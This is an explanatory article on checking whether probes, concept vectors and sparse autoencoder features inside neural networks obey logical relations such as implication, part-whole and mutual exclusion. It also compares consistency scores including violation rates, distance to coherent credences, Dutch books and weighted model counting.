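# Testing whether a model's internal concepts obey logical relations such as part-whole and mutual exclusion

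## Concepts, probes and the logical relations between them

A neural network, such as a language model or an image classifier, turns its input into an output through many intermediate calculations. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to understand these calculations. One of its standard tools is the probe, a small classifier that detects a single concept, such as "dog", from the numbers inside the model. Every dog is an animal and no dog is a cat, so a researcher who has a probe for each of these concepts can check whether their outputs are consistent with each other, as well as whether each probe works. If the "dog" probe gives a photograph a high score and the "animal" probe gives it a low one, the fault may lie in the model, in one of the probes, or in the rule the researcher wrote to relate the two concepts.

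### Three ways to read a concept

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation at that layer and position. OLMo-2 1B, one of the small open models probed in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), has 16 layers, and its activation vectors have 2,048 entries. Image networks work in much the same way, with places in the picture instead of tokens. A concept is any property of an input or an object that people can name, such as "dog" or "is a group" (a kind of structure in algebra).

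A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p(dog) = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To train the probe, a researcher collects activations on inputs that contain dogs and on inputs that don't, then adjusts w and b until the output is near 1 for the dog inputs and near 0 for the rest. This doesn't change the model itself. A text has one activation per token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which credits linear probes to Alain and Bengio in 2016, computes w · a at every token and averages the results. Reblitz-Richardson averages the activations first, which gives the same result for a finished linear probe. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*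 (2026) includes a more elaborate design, an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token position.

Tests of logical consistency need several probes, which should not be trained to agree. Reblitz-Richardson built six, one for each category of moral foundations theory, a psychological account that sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness and loyalty. Each probe learned from 32 moral sentences and 32 matched neutral ones, with no reference to the other five, so any relation among the six had to come from the activations and the training sentences. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training examples, so many different settings of w might separate the two groups. Reblitz-Richardson therefore retrained each probe on 200 resamplings of its data to see whether the weights kept pointing the same way.

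A probe may score well without detecting the intended concept. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) point out in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that the probe is trained separately from the model, so it may pick up a correlation between the activation and the concept that the model doesn't use. For example, if every text about dogs in the probe's training set mentioned a leash, the "dog" probe could be detecting leashes instead.

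The concept vector does without a trained classifier. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computes one for each of 201 mathematical concepts by simple subtraction. Carried over to dogs, the recipe is

v(dog) = μ(dog) − μ̄

where μ(dog) is the mean activation on texts about dogs and μ̄ is the average of such means over all the concepts in the collection. The "dog" score of a new text is the length of its activation's projection on the direction of v(dog), negative if it points the other way. Unlike a probe's output, this score has no built-in midpoint, so somebody has to choose the value above which "dog" counts as present.

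The baseline subtracted to form the concept vectors also affects the angles between them. If the collection held only "dog", "cat" and "animal", the three vectors would add up to zero, so the "dog" vector would have to point away from "cat" or from "animal", whatever the model had learned. With 201 concepts this effect is slight, but it is a good reason to check the baseline before interpreting the angles as evidence of logical relations.

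Probes and concept vectors both start from a concept that a person has picked. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form, which with a common choice of nonlinearity is

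f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f is much longer than a, and training pushes most of its entries to zero while keeping enough information to rebuild a from the rest. Each entry is a sparse autoencoder feature. If one of them becomes active on dog texts and hardly anywhere else, a researcher may label it "dog". That label is a person's guess, made afterwards. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, calls these units "latents" for this reason: whether they match the features that the model itself uses is still to be shown.

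"Readout" is a convenient word for any of these methods, since the logical tests apply to all of them.

### Implication, exclusion and kinds

Researchers who build knowledge bases treat a concept as a logical predicate, something true or false of a thing, and characterise it by its relations to other concepts. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) applies this view to neural networks, where the relations constrain which combinations of readouts are allowed.

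Implication holds between "dog" and "animal" when, for every x, if x is a dog then x is an animal. Mutual exclusion holds between "dog" and "cat" when there is no x that is both. With yes-or-no readings, each constraint rules out exactly one of four combinations:

| Readings (first concept, second concept) | "dog" implies "animal" | "dog" excludes "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | allowed | violation |
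| yes, no | violation | allowed |
| no, yes | allowed | allowed |
| no, no | allowed | allowed |

Take a probe for "dog" whose weighted sum on some photograph is 2.2, and one for "animal" whose sum is −0.4. The outputs are about 0.90 and 0.40. With a cutoff at 0.5 the photograph has a dog in it and no animal, which is a violation. (A cutoff throws away information, and there are graded scores that keep it.)

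This way of writing the rules comes from image classification. In *Large-Scale Object Classification using Label Relation Graphs*, Deng, Ding and colleagues drew labels as points in a graph, with one kind of line for inclusion and another for exclusion. Two labels with no line between them, such as "husky" and "puppy", may overlap freely. Some rules follow from others, so a short list can generate many tests. If "animal" includes "dog" and "dog" includes "husky", then "animal" includes "husky", and if dogs and cats exclude each other, so do huskies and cats. Rules can also conflict. If "dog" both included and excluded "husky", no object could be a husky.

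Independent classifiers can label an object a husky but not a dog. To prevent this, Deng and colleagues built a classifier that gives such combinations zero probability. This improves the labels, but it can't be used to test whether the underlying network has learned the rules, because the classifier's outputs follow them regardless.

Implication constrains readings. Being a dog implies being an animal because a dog is a kind of animal, which is an is-a relation. *Measuring and Improving the Quality of World Knowledge Extracted From WordNet* (Kaplan and Schubert, 2001) gives the standard truth condition for this relation: Q is a kind of P when, for every x, Q(x) implies P(x). WordNet, a lexical database begun at Princeton in 1985, is a popular source of such pairs, but it was built using a looser test. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) counts a link as right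 if native speakers accept a sentence like "a maple is a kind of tree".

Some pairs pass the looser test but fail the strict one. "Gold is a noble metal" sounds fine, but "gold" here names a particular element that is a member of the set of noble metals, and membership has different logical consequences from inclusion. In a random sample of 200 WordNet links, one of the two authors judged that 37 expressed membership. A tester who treats every link as an implication is therefore bound to include some rules that aren't true in the required sense.

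### Parts and wholes

The part-whole relation looks similar on paper and behaves quite differently. "Dog" and "animal" are two descriptions of one thing. A head and a person are two things, and the relation is true of a pair (x, y) when x is a component of y. The rule that a tester wants, that heads come with people, therefore needs a second object:

for every x, if x is a head, there is some y such that y is a person and x is part of y

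On a single object the two concepts actually exclude each other, since a head is not a person.

*Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) shows how a computer can check whether pedestrian-detection networks follow the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. The rule is written in terms of image pixels. If a pixel p lies on a body part, some pixel q close to p must lie on a person. Closeness stands in for "part of", which the network does not output. In the simplest version, p and q are the same pixel, and the rule becomes an ordinary implication that a pixel on an arm should also be a pixel on a person. The part-whole relation can be written as an implication here because the concepts apply to pixels rather than whole objects.

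The rule that a part implies its whole still has exceptions. A mannequin has a head but is not a person, and a wheel lying in a garage is not part of a car. The rule that dogs are animals has no such exceptions, because every dog is an animal. Schwalbe and colleagues include "usually" in their part-whole rule and warn that a violation is not necessarily an error. When they examined the images with the worst scores, they found that one of their detectors seemed to confuse the features of people with those of animals and puppets.

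The rule is even weaker in the other direction, from whole to part. Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, distinguish necessary parts from optional ones: a sofa almost has to have a cushion but doesn't need a footstool, though a footstool is part of the sofa if there is one. Part-whole relations also don't chain reliably. A branch is part of a tree and the tree is part of a forest, but people hesitate to call the branch part of the forest, because belonging to a collection is a different relation from being a component. Is-a relations do chain reliably. According to Proietti and Lenci, antisymmetry holds for parts without exception: if the wheel is part of the car, the car is not part of the wheel. Antisymmetry is therefore the safest part-whole rule to test, though it is also fairly easy to satisfy.

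A part can also belong to many different wholes. Miller and colleagues list a dozen things that have a point, including arrows, fishhooks and pencils, so a reading of "point" does not imply any particular one. It is easy to attach a part at the wrong level. A rule that wheels are parts of vehicles implies that sleds have wheels, because sleds are vehicles. WordNet's makers had to add a special entry for wheeled vehicles to prevent this inference. A test built on the uncorrected rule would count a correct reading of a sled as a violation.

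### When the rule is at fault

Mutual exclusion causes a surprising number of these false alarms. No animal is both a dog and a cat, but a photograph or a sentence can include both animals. The truth condition applies to a single x, so if the "dog" and "cat" readouts each describe the whole image, two high scores don't violate it. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into classes, contains many such images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) shows one from the class "computer mouse" that also contains objects from at least 11 other classes, including a printer and a desk. A tester who assumed that an image can contain only one class would count many correct readouts as violations.

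Deng and colleagues avoid this by defining their relations for labels of the same object. That settles which x the rule is about, but the tester still has to know which concepts exclude each other, which WordNet doesn't record. For their ImageNet experiment in *Probabilistic Label Relation Graphs with Ising Models*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2015) assumed that any two labels exclude each other unless one includes the other. This doesn't hold in general. WordNet places "child", "male" and "female" side by side under "person", but a child can be male or female, and a piano is both a musical instrument and a piece of furniture. Ding and colleagues reduce the harm by making a forbidden combination unlikely instead of impossible, which suits their aim of labelling pictures well. But the false rules remain, so for a test of a model's concepts it seems better to go through the pairs by hand and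 remove the bad ones.

### Answers, topics and truths

Another approach is to question the model directly, as Proietti and Lenci do with questions about parts and wholes. They also compare the probabilities that language models assign to "the wheel is a part of the car" and to the same sentence with the nouns swapped, and they look for the relation in the models' word vectors. They found that questioning and comparing probabilities can give mixed results about the same models. Even if a model answers every question about dogs and animals correctly, its answers don't establish whether readings taken from its activations obey the same rule.

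Readings from activations are of two kinds, which are easy to confuse. A concept reading usually registers what a text is about. A truth reading comes from a truth probe, which predicts whether a statement is true. "A dog is a cat" is about both dogs and cats, so it should have high concept readings for both but a low truth reading. Mutual exclusion therefore applies to truth readings. If Rex is one animal, "Rex is a dog" and "Rex is a cat" should not both have high truth readings.

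The meaning of implication shifts in the same way. Whether an is-a relation holds depends on the objects that fall under the concepts, not on texts about them. Every tree in the mathematical sense is a graph, but a page about trees need not be about graphs in general. Gangloff computes concept vectors from texts that use a concept, and separately trains a probe to tell whether a given object is an instance of a given structure. The inclusion rule applies directly only to readings of the second kind, which classify individual objects. For truth readings, it becomes a rule about credences, the degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that researchers attribute to a model, often based on a probe's output. The credence in "Rex is a dog" should not exceed the credence in "Rex is an animal".

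Even when the rules are well stated, researchers disagree about whether a violation shows that the model's credences are incoherent, meaning no single probability distribution could produce them, or only that the probe is faulty. They also disagree about whether consistency can be evidence, without any labelled examples, that a probe has found what the model represents as true.

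## How to score consistency across several concepts

The simplest consistency score counts the inputs that break a rule. Other scores account for how far the readings conflict. These scores sometimes rank the same two sets of readings in opposite orders.

### Counting violations

Suppose a "dog" probe fires on 50 photographs out of 1,000, meaning that its output passes a chosen cutoff, and the "animal" probe fires on only 40 of those 50. The violation rate is the share of the child concept's firings that the parent misses:

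violation rate = (inputs where "dog" fires and "animal" doesn't) / (inputs where "dog" fires) = 10 / 50 = 20%

Dividing by all 1,000 photographs would give 1% instead. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) defines both measures. The 20% is a conditional violation and the 1% is a global violation. The global figure can be low just because the rule rarely applies. For example, a "dog" probe that never fires can't break the rule. Li and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The rule was that if sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. The model broke this rule on 18.6% of all pairs, but on 60.3% of the pairs where it had predicted a contradiction in at least one direction.

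Whether 20% is a bad result depends on how often the parent fires, because a parent that fires on every photograph misses none of the child's firings, even if the two concepts are unrelated. If "animal" fires on 300 of the 1,000 photographs and has no connection with "dog", it should miss about 70% of the "dog" firings, so a rate of 20% suggests a real link. If "animal" fires on 900, it should miss only about 10% by chance, so 20% is worse than chance.

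People who work on sparse autoencoders often use one minus the violation rate (80% here), which *Tree SAE* (2026) calls activation coverage. That paper treats high coverage as necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child relation. In its example, a feature has perfect coverage from a supposed parent even though the inputs that activate the feature are unrelated to the parent's concept. The parent fires on those inputs at a spuriously low level, but any level above zero counts toward coverage. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) lists essentially the same condition, called Activation Implication, among its requirements for a concept hierarchy.

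A cutoff also hides the size of a conflict. With a cutoff of 0.5, readings of 0.51 for "dog" and 0.49 for "animal" count as a violation, while 0.95 and 0.55 do not, although the second pair breaks the rule by much more. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) therefore records both how often the child's reading exceeds the parent's and by how much, max(0, child − parent). This excess is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.40 for the second.

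Matta and colleagues' experiment also shows how a low violation rate can mislead. They took questions that need two steps and compared a language model's confidence on the whole question with its confidence on the second step alone, given the answer to the first. Getting the whole question right requires getting the second step right, so confidence on the whole question should not be higher. When they measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, the model's scores broke this rule on 31% of questions. With confidence scores that clustered near 0 or 1, the figure was 4.9%. They attribute the lower rate to this clustering, since two scores that are both nearly 1 can hardly break the rule. The experiment tested confidence in a model's answers, but the same can happen with a probe whose training has pushed its outputs close to 0 or 1.

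### Distance to the nearest coherent credences

Comparing concepts two at a time can miss a contradiction among three. Suppose truth probes give a credence of 0.5 that Rex is a dog, 0.4 that Rex is a cat and 0.6 that Rex is an animal. Every pair is consistent, because the credences for "dog" and "cat" are each below the one for "animal" and add up to 0.9, which is within the limit of 1 for mutually exclusive possibilities. But dogs and cats are separate kinds of animal, so the credence for "animal" has to be at least 0.9, the sum of the other two.

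Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, offer a general way to catch this. It starts from a list of every combination of truth values that the rules allow:

| What Rex is | "dog" | "cat" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a cat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| some other animal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| not an animal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Credences are coherent if they are a weighted average of these rows, where the weights are the probabilities of the four cases. Each row is also a point in three-dimensional space, and the coherent credences fill the tetrahedron with these points as its corners. A tetrahedron is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents or holes. Its four faces give the complete set of constraints: "dog" is at least 0, "cat" is at least 0, "animal" is at most 1, and "dog" plus "cat" is at most "animal". The readings for Rex violate the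 last constraint.

Hess and Levine define the incoherence of a set of readings q as its distance from the nearest point p in the polytope C:

incoherence(q) = min over p in C of Σ ℓ(pᵢ, qᵢ)

The function ℓ measures how far apart two credences are, and the simplest choice is the squared difference. For Rex, the sum of "dog" and "cat" exceeds "animal" by 0.3. All three readings have equal weight in the violated constraint, so the smallest correction lowers "dog" and "cat" by 0.1 each and raises "animal" by 0.1. The nearest coherent point is therefore 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, at a squared distance of 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.03. It corresponds to a 40% chance that Rex is a dog, a 30% chance that Rex is a cat and a 30% chance that Rex isn't an animal.

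Another choice for ℓ is the binary Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability differs from another:

ℓ(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For Rex this makes little difference, since the nearest point moves only to about 0.39, 0.30 and 0.70. It matters more for probabilities near 0 and 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compares two pairs of probabilities for an event and its negation, which should add up to 1. The first pair is 0.5 and 0.6, and the second is 0.89 and 0.01. Both sums are off by 0.1, so the squared distance is 0.005 for both. With the divergence, the first pair scores about 0.01 and the second about 0.057. That seems right if the difference between a 1% and an 11% chance matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

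Noisy measurements can't be expected to be exactly coherent. Paleka and colleagues point out that an election model might give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next and still be useful, so they count a check as failed only when its score reaches 0.01, about the level of the 0.5 and 0.6 forecast. Any such tolerance is a judgment call. For probes, a reasonable starting point would be how much the readings change when a researcher retrains the probes on resampled data.

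The list of concepts can include repeats, so a tester can put several probes for "dog" into one calculation. If the probes disagree, their readings are incoherent even when no rule connects "dog" with another concept. Including repeats makes it easier to merge estimates, but the total then combines disagreement between probes for one concept with conflict between different concepts. Hess and Levine also propose training probes to minimise incoherence, which is different from testing probes that were trained without that objective.

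*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) applies a distance of this kind to truth probes on 12 language models. The probes give each statement three probabilities, for true, false and neither. For a pair of statements P and x, the researchers also probe the sentence "Given x, P" and calculate how much the nine probabilities would have to change to become consistent. The root-mean-square change had medians between 0.015 and 0.062. Rex's readings need a change of 0.1 on the same scale, but the comparison is only rough because the two cases follow different logics.

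Those medians can only be judged small against a baseline, because loose constraints are easy to satisfy by chance. If a tester drew Rex's three readings at random between 0 and 1, one set in six would be coherent, because the tetrahedron fills a sixth of the cube of possible readings. If the only rule were that "dog" implies "animal", half of all random pairs would pass. Comparing the real distance with the distance for shuffled readings would show how much of the agreement goes beyond chance.

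### What incoherence costs

The distance has a practical meaning in terms of bets. A bet on a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. If someone must buy and sell these bets at prices equal to their credences, a set of bets that makes them lose money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) tests language models using Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a Dutch book exists exactly when the credences are incoherent. The test needs no labelled answers, because the tester only has to know how the statements are related, not which are true.

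An opponent can exploit the readings for Rex by selling a third of a bet on "dog" and a third of a bet on "cat", and buying a third of a bet on "animal". At the quoted prices, the opponent takes in (0.5 + 0.4 − 0.6) / 3 = 0.1. If Rex is a dog or a cat, the payout on "animal" covers what the opponent owes. If Rex is some other animal, the opponent gains another third, and if Rex isn't an animal, none of the bets pays out. So the opponent makes at least 0.1 in every case, on a total stake of 1. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates a known result that the best guaranteed profit equals the distance to the polytope, when distance is measured by the largest change to any single credence. The smallest repair of the readings for Rex changes every credence by 0.1.

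An opponent who may bet on only two of the statements about Rex at a time can't make a sure profit. Dragonevskiy shows that checks on pairs or triples can understate the incoherence in a larger set but never overstate it. A full check is much harder, because n concepts can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of truth values. The problem is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Trees of kinds are much easier to check. If the branches at every level exclude each other, the most specific concept that applies to an object determines which of the others apply, so n concepts allow only n + 1 combinations, or four for the three concepts about Rex. Labels that overlap freely, such as "husky" and "puppy", make the full check hard again.

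A second argument against incoherence is based on accuracy and doesn't involve bets. Suppose a forecaster is penalised for each credence by the square of its difference from 1 if the statement is true, or from 0 if it is false. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Someone whose estimate is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, exaggerating would lower the expected penalty, from 0.48 for reporting 0.6 to 0.47 for reporting 0.65.

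Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with a lower total penalty, whatever happens. A coherent forecast has no such rival. For Rex, the nearest coherent point is one forecast that does the job:

| What Rex turns out to be | Penalty for 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | Penalty for 0.4, 0.3, 0.7 |
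|---|---|---|
| a dog | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| a cat | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| some other animal | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| not an animal | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The reason is geometric. With squared penalties, the total penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner of the polytope that represents the truth. Moving from a point outside a convex shape to the nearest point in it brings you closer to every point in the shape, including its corners. The squared distance to each corner falls by at least the square of the distance moved, which for Rex is 0.03. The table shows exactly that reduction in three cases and a larger one in the fourth. For other proper scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a generalisation of it. Their proof assumes that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each statement, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper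 Scoring Rules* (2021) reports that later work proved the result under much weaker conditions.

The guarantee applies to the total penalty, not to each credence. If Rex is a dog, lowering "dog" from 0.5 to 0.4 makes that credence less accurate, but the other two improve enough to make up for it. A coherent forecast can also score worse than an incoherent one. Complete certainty that Rex is a cat is coherent, but if Rex is a dog, its penalty is 2, compared with 0.57 for the incoherent forecast. Paleka and colleagues tried correcting a language model's forecasts by making them consistent with its answers to related questions. The forecasts became more consistent on the kinds of check used for the correction, but not on other kinds, and they didn't become more accurate.

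### Weighted model counting

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, take a different approach in a framework called ModelLog. They treat each reading as the chance that a separate coin lands on "yes", and ask how likely the coins are to land in a combination that the rule allows. The calculation is called weighted model counting. For each allowed combination, it multiplies the readings of the concepts that are present by one minus the readings of those that are absent, and then it adds up the products. With 0.9 for "dog" and 0.4 for "animal", the allowed combinations for the implication contribute:

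- both present: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- "animal" only: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04
- neither: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

The total is 0.46. A quicker route is to subtract the one forbidden combination, which gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46 again.

ModelLog applies this to the words that a language model predicts next. Each reading represents whether a word is an acceptable continuation of a text. A word's raw probability is a poor guide to this because the total is divided among many acceptable words, so Richardson and colleagues adjust for the number of plausible alternatives. After "A computer is not an", one small model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055, which the adjustment raised to 0.58. After "A computer is an", the adjusted figure for the same word was 0.001. A probe doesn't divide its output among rival words, so it wouldn't need this correction.

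Some rules are easier to satisfy than others, so ModelLog compares the total with a chance baseline, the share of all combinations that the rule allows. This is the total that readings of 0.5 would produce. An implication allows three combinations out of four, so its baseline is 0.75. The rescaled score is

ρ = (total − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A score of 1 means the rule holds for certain, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative score means worse. For the readings of 0.9 and 0.4, ρ = (0.46 − 0.75) / 0.25 = −1.16. Many of the language models' predictions in Richardson and colleagues' tests also scored below zero.

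The baseline also yields a measure of how much a rule tells you, which Richardson and colleagues call its informativeness:

I = −log₂(baseline)

A rule's information content is the number of bits gained by learning that the rule holds, if all combinations of truth values were equally likely before. An implication between two statements allows three of the four combinations, so it carries −log₂(0.75), or about 0.415 bits. An exclusive-or, which says that exactly one of the two statements is true, allows two combinations and carries 1 bit. ModelLog uses exclusive-or to test mutual exclusion, but mutual exclusion also allows both statements to be false. For example, "Rex is a dog" and "Rex is a cat" are both false if Rex is a horse. Mutual exclusion therefore carries only 0.415 bits, the same as an implication. An exclusive-or test is fair only if the tester knows that one of the two statements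 must be true.

The baseline assumes that each concept is present half the time, which is seldom true of real concepts. Two unrelated probes that both read 0.01 on a typical photograph satisfy the implication with a total of 0.99, which gives a ρ of 0.96. A high average ρ over a large collection of photographs with few dogs would therefore be very weak evidence that the model treats "dog" as implying "animal". The global violation rate has the same weakness.

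Weighted model counting conflicts with the distance measure even in simple cases. Credences of 0.5 in both "Rex is a dog" and "Rex is an animal" are coherent, because Rex could be either a dog or a robot with equal probability. Their distance to the polytope is therefore zero. But the weighted count is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which equals the baseline, so ρ is 0. The count treats the two statements as independent, although in this example they are either both true or both false. It therefore gives a probability of 0.25 to the impossible case where Rex is a dog but not an animal.

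The opposite disagreement also happens. With Rex's three original readings, the combinations allowed by all the rules have a total weight of 0.60. Four of the eight possible combinations are allowed, so the baseline is 0.5 and ρ is 0.2. This score is better than chance, even though the readings are open to a Dutch book.

*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) shows that this problem is general. It studies neural networks trained to obey logical rules and proves that independent readings can satisfy a rule with certainty only if some of them are exactly 0 or 1 and those alone guarantee the rule. In its example, the red and green lights of a traffic light can't both be on. The weighted count is 1 − p(red) × p(green), which reaches 1 only if one of the probabilities is zero. A network whose probabilities leave open which light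 is off therefore scores below 1, even if it has learned that the lights are never both on.

Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that training on such a score makes networks overconfident. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) dispute this in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*. They built a version of the traffic light problem from images of handwritten digits and didn't find this overconfidence. They attribute the earlier result to van Krieken and colleagues training only on examples that satisfy the rule, whereas the original method also uses examples that break it. This matters for training but doesn't change how the score is calculated, so two readings of 0.5 still score at chance. Richardson and colleagues list independence among their framework's limitations and defend it as a deliberate simplification, since each reading comes from a separate query to the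 model. That is reasonable, because two separate readings contain no information about how the truth of one statement depends on the truth of the other. But assuming independence means that a low ρ can reflect uncertainty as well as a conflict.

### Choosing a score

Fuzzy logic can also assign a degree of truth directly to the implication. If a is the reading for the child and b the reading for the parent, the Łukasiewicz version is min(1, 1 − a + b), the product version is min(1, b/a), and the Gödel version is 1 when a ≤ b and b otherwise. Schwalbe and colleagues, who use such formulas in their monitor for pedestrian detectors, warn that the product and Gödel versions are unstable when both readings are small. For a = 0.02 and b = 0.01, the product version gives 0.5 and the Gödel version 0.01, while the Łukasiewicz version gives 0.99.

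For the rule that "dog" implies "animal", the scores compare as follows:

| "dog", "animal" | Cutoff at 0.5 | Squared distance (0 is best) | Rescaled count ρ (1 is best) | Łukasiewicz truth (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.40 | violation | 0.125 | −1.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.95, 0.55 | passes | 0.080 | −0.71 | 0.60 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | violation | 0.005 | −0.21 | 0.90 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | passes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
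| 0.02, 0.01 | passes | 0.00005 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The last two rows rank in opposite order under distance and the rescaled count. Readings of 0.5 for both dog and animal are coherent but don't indicate whether either concept is present. Readings of 0.02 for dog and 0.01 for animal are slightly incoherent, but they leave very little probability for a dog that isn't an animal.

For truth probes, distance seems the best default, because their outputs are meant to be credences and a model may reasonably be unsure. It also handles many rules at once. It should be reported with a measure of how confident the readings are, since total certainty about any allowed combination is always coherent. Dragonevskiy found that in a 7-billion-parameter language model, almost perfect coherence accompanied almost complete confidence on most items, and regards part of that coherence as degenerate. Weighted model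 counting suits a tester who wants definite answers that fit the rule, or who needs to compare rules of different strength.

Sparse autoencoder features and concept vectors don't produce probabilities, so the tester must convert their scores before using distance or weighted counting. The violation rate works on them directly, because a feature is either active or zero, and the tester has to choose a cutoff for a concept vector anyway. Fuzzy truth values take little enough computation to calculate at every pixel of an image, which makes them useful for locating a conflict. But this method checks one formula at a time and can miss a contradiction like Rex's if the tester only writes rules for pairs of concepts.

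If a part-whole rule such as "a head implies a person" has even one possible exception, such as a mannequin, then "head present, person absent" becomes an allowed combination. The polytope for the two concepts then fills the whole square of possible readings, and every pair of credences is coherent, so distance from the polytope can't test a rule that only usually holds. For such a rule, it makes more sense to count violations and compare their rate with how often heads actually appear without a person.

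## The view that violations show an incoherent model

When two good probes give readings that break a rule, such as 0.9 for "dog" and 0.4 for "animal", the probes may be accurate and the model itself inconsistent. The arguments for this view are based on how language models learn and on contradictions in what they write. Most of the evidence comes from outputs rather than activations, so it bears on probes only indirectly.

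### Why training might leave contradictions in place

A language model learns by predicting the next token. Its loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the model to minimise the total loss. Each term depends on a single context, so no term compares the model's predictions in two contexts. Richardson and colleagues give the example of "When driving, it is not safe to drink", after which training may teach a model that "alcohol" is a sensible next word. The loss doesn't directly penalise the same word after "When driving, it is safe to drink".

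In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) considered worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games. They proved that a model has recovered the rules if, after every legal sequence, it gives positive probability to exactly the legal next steps. Nearly perfect prediction doesn't guarantee that the model has recovered the rules. In their example, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random can pick an illegal move only after a column fills up. If each column holds 1,000 disks, the model predicts a legal move in over 99% of positions without having learned anything about the board.

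The conflicting-heuristics hypothesis is that models learn shortcuts that each work well enough in the contexts where they developed. One might complete sentences about dogs while another judges whether such sentences are true, and training need not make the two consistent. There is some evidence of this kind of separation. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified self and that's not a bug* reports that researchers at Anthropic found that its model Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one for confirming that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. One of the researchers, Josh Batson, compares a model that contradicts itself to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another. But separate mechanisms can still give consistent answers, as these two presumably do about bananas.

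*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models contradict themselves. A model first writes either an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme (an imperfect rhyme). In a separate query, it judges whether its output fits the concept. A model with a mistaken but consistent idea of slant rhymes would give matching answers. The incoherence score, which rises with the share of mismatches, ranged from 0.02 to 0.64 across models and concepts. Some mismatches could reflect a lack of skill, since a model that recognises slant rhymes but can't write them would also fail.

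### A map with impossible streets

The best-known evidence for an incoherent internal model comes from Vafa and colleagues, who trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a start, a destination and a series of turns. They trained separate models on shortest paths, shortest paths with noise added, and random walks. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal, and a linear probe could recover the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

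The researchers then tested the models for consistency. Two rides at the same intersection with the same destination have the same legal continuations. On a scale where a perfect model scores 1, the models trained on shortest paths, noisy paths and random walks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, which had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors didn't seem to explain this, because real routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to Manhattan. The models were also fragile. Forcing the shortest-path model to take the legal turn it rated least likely 1% of the time cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 66%.

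Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a faithful map in the activations of a model trained on random walks. They computed a concept vector for each intersection, and these vectors identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The model also used these vectors to choose turns. When the researchers replaced the vector for the taxi's position with the vector for a different intersection in 200 test scenes, the model chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of cases.

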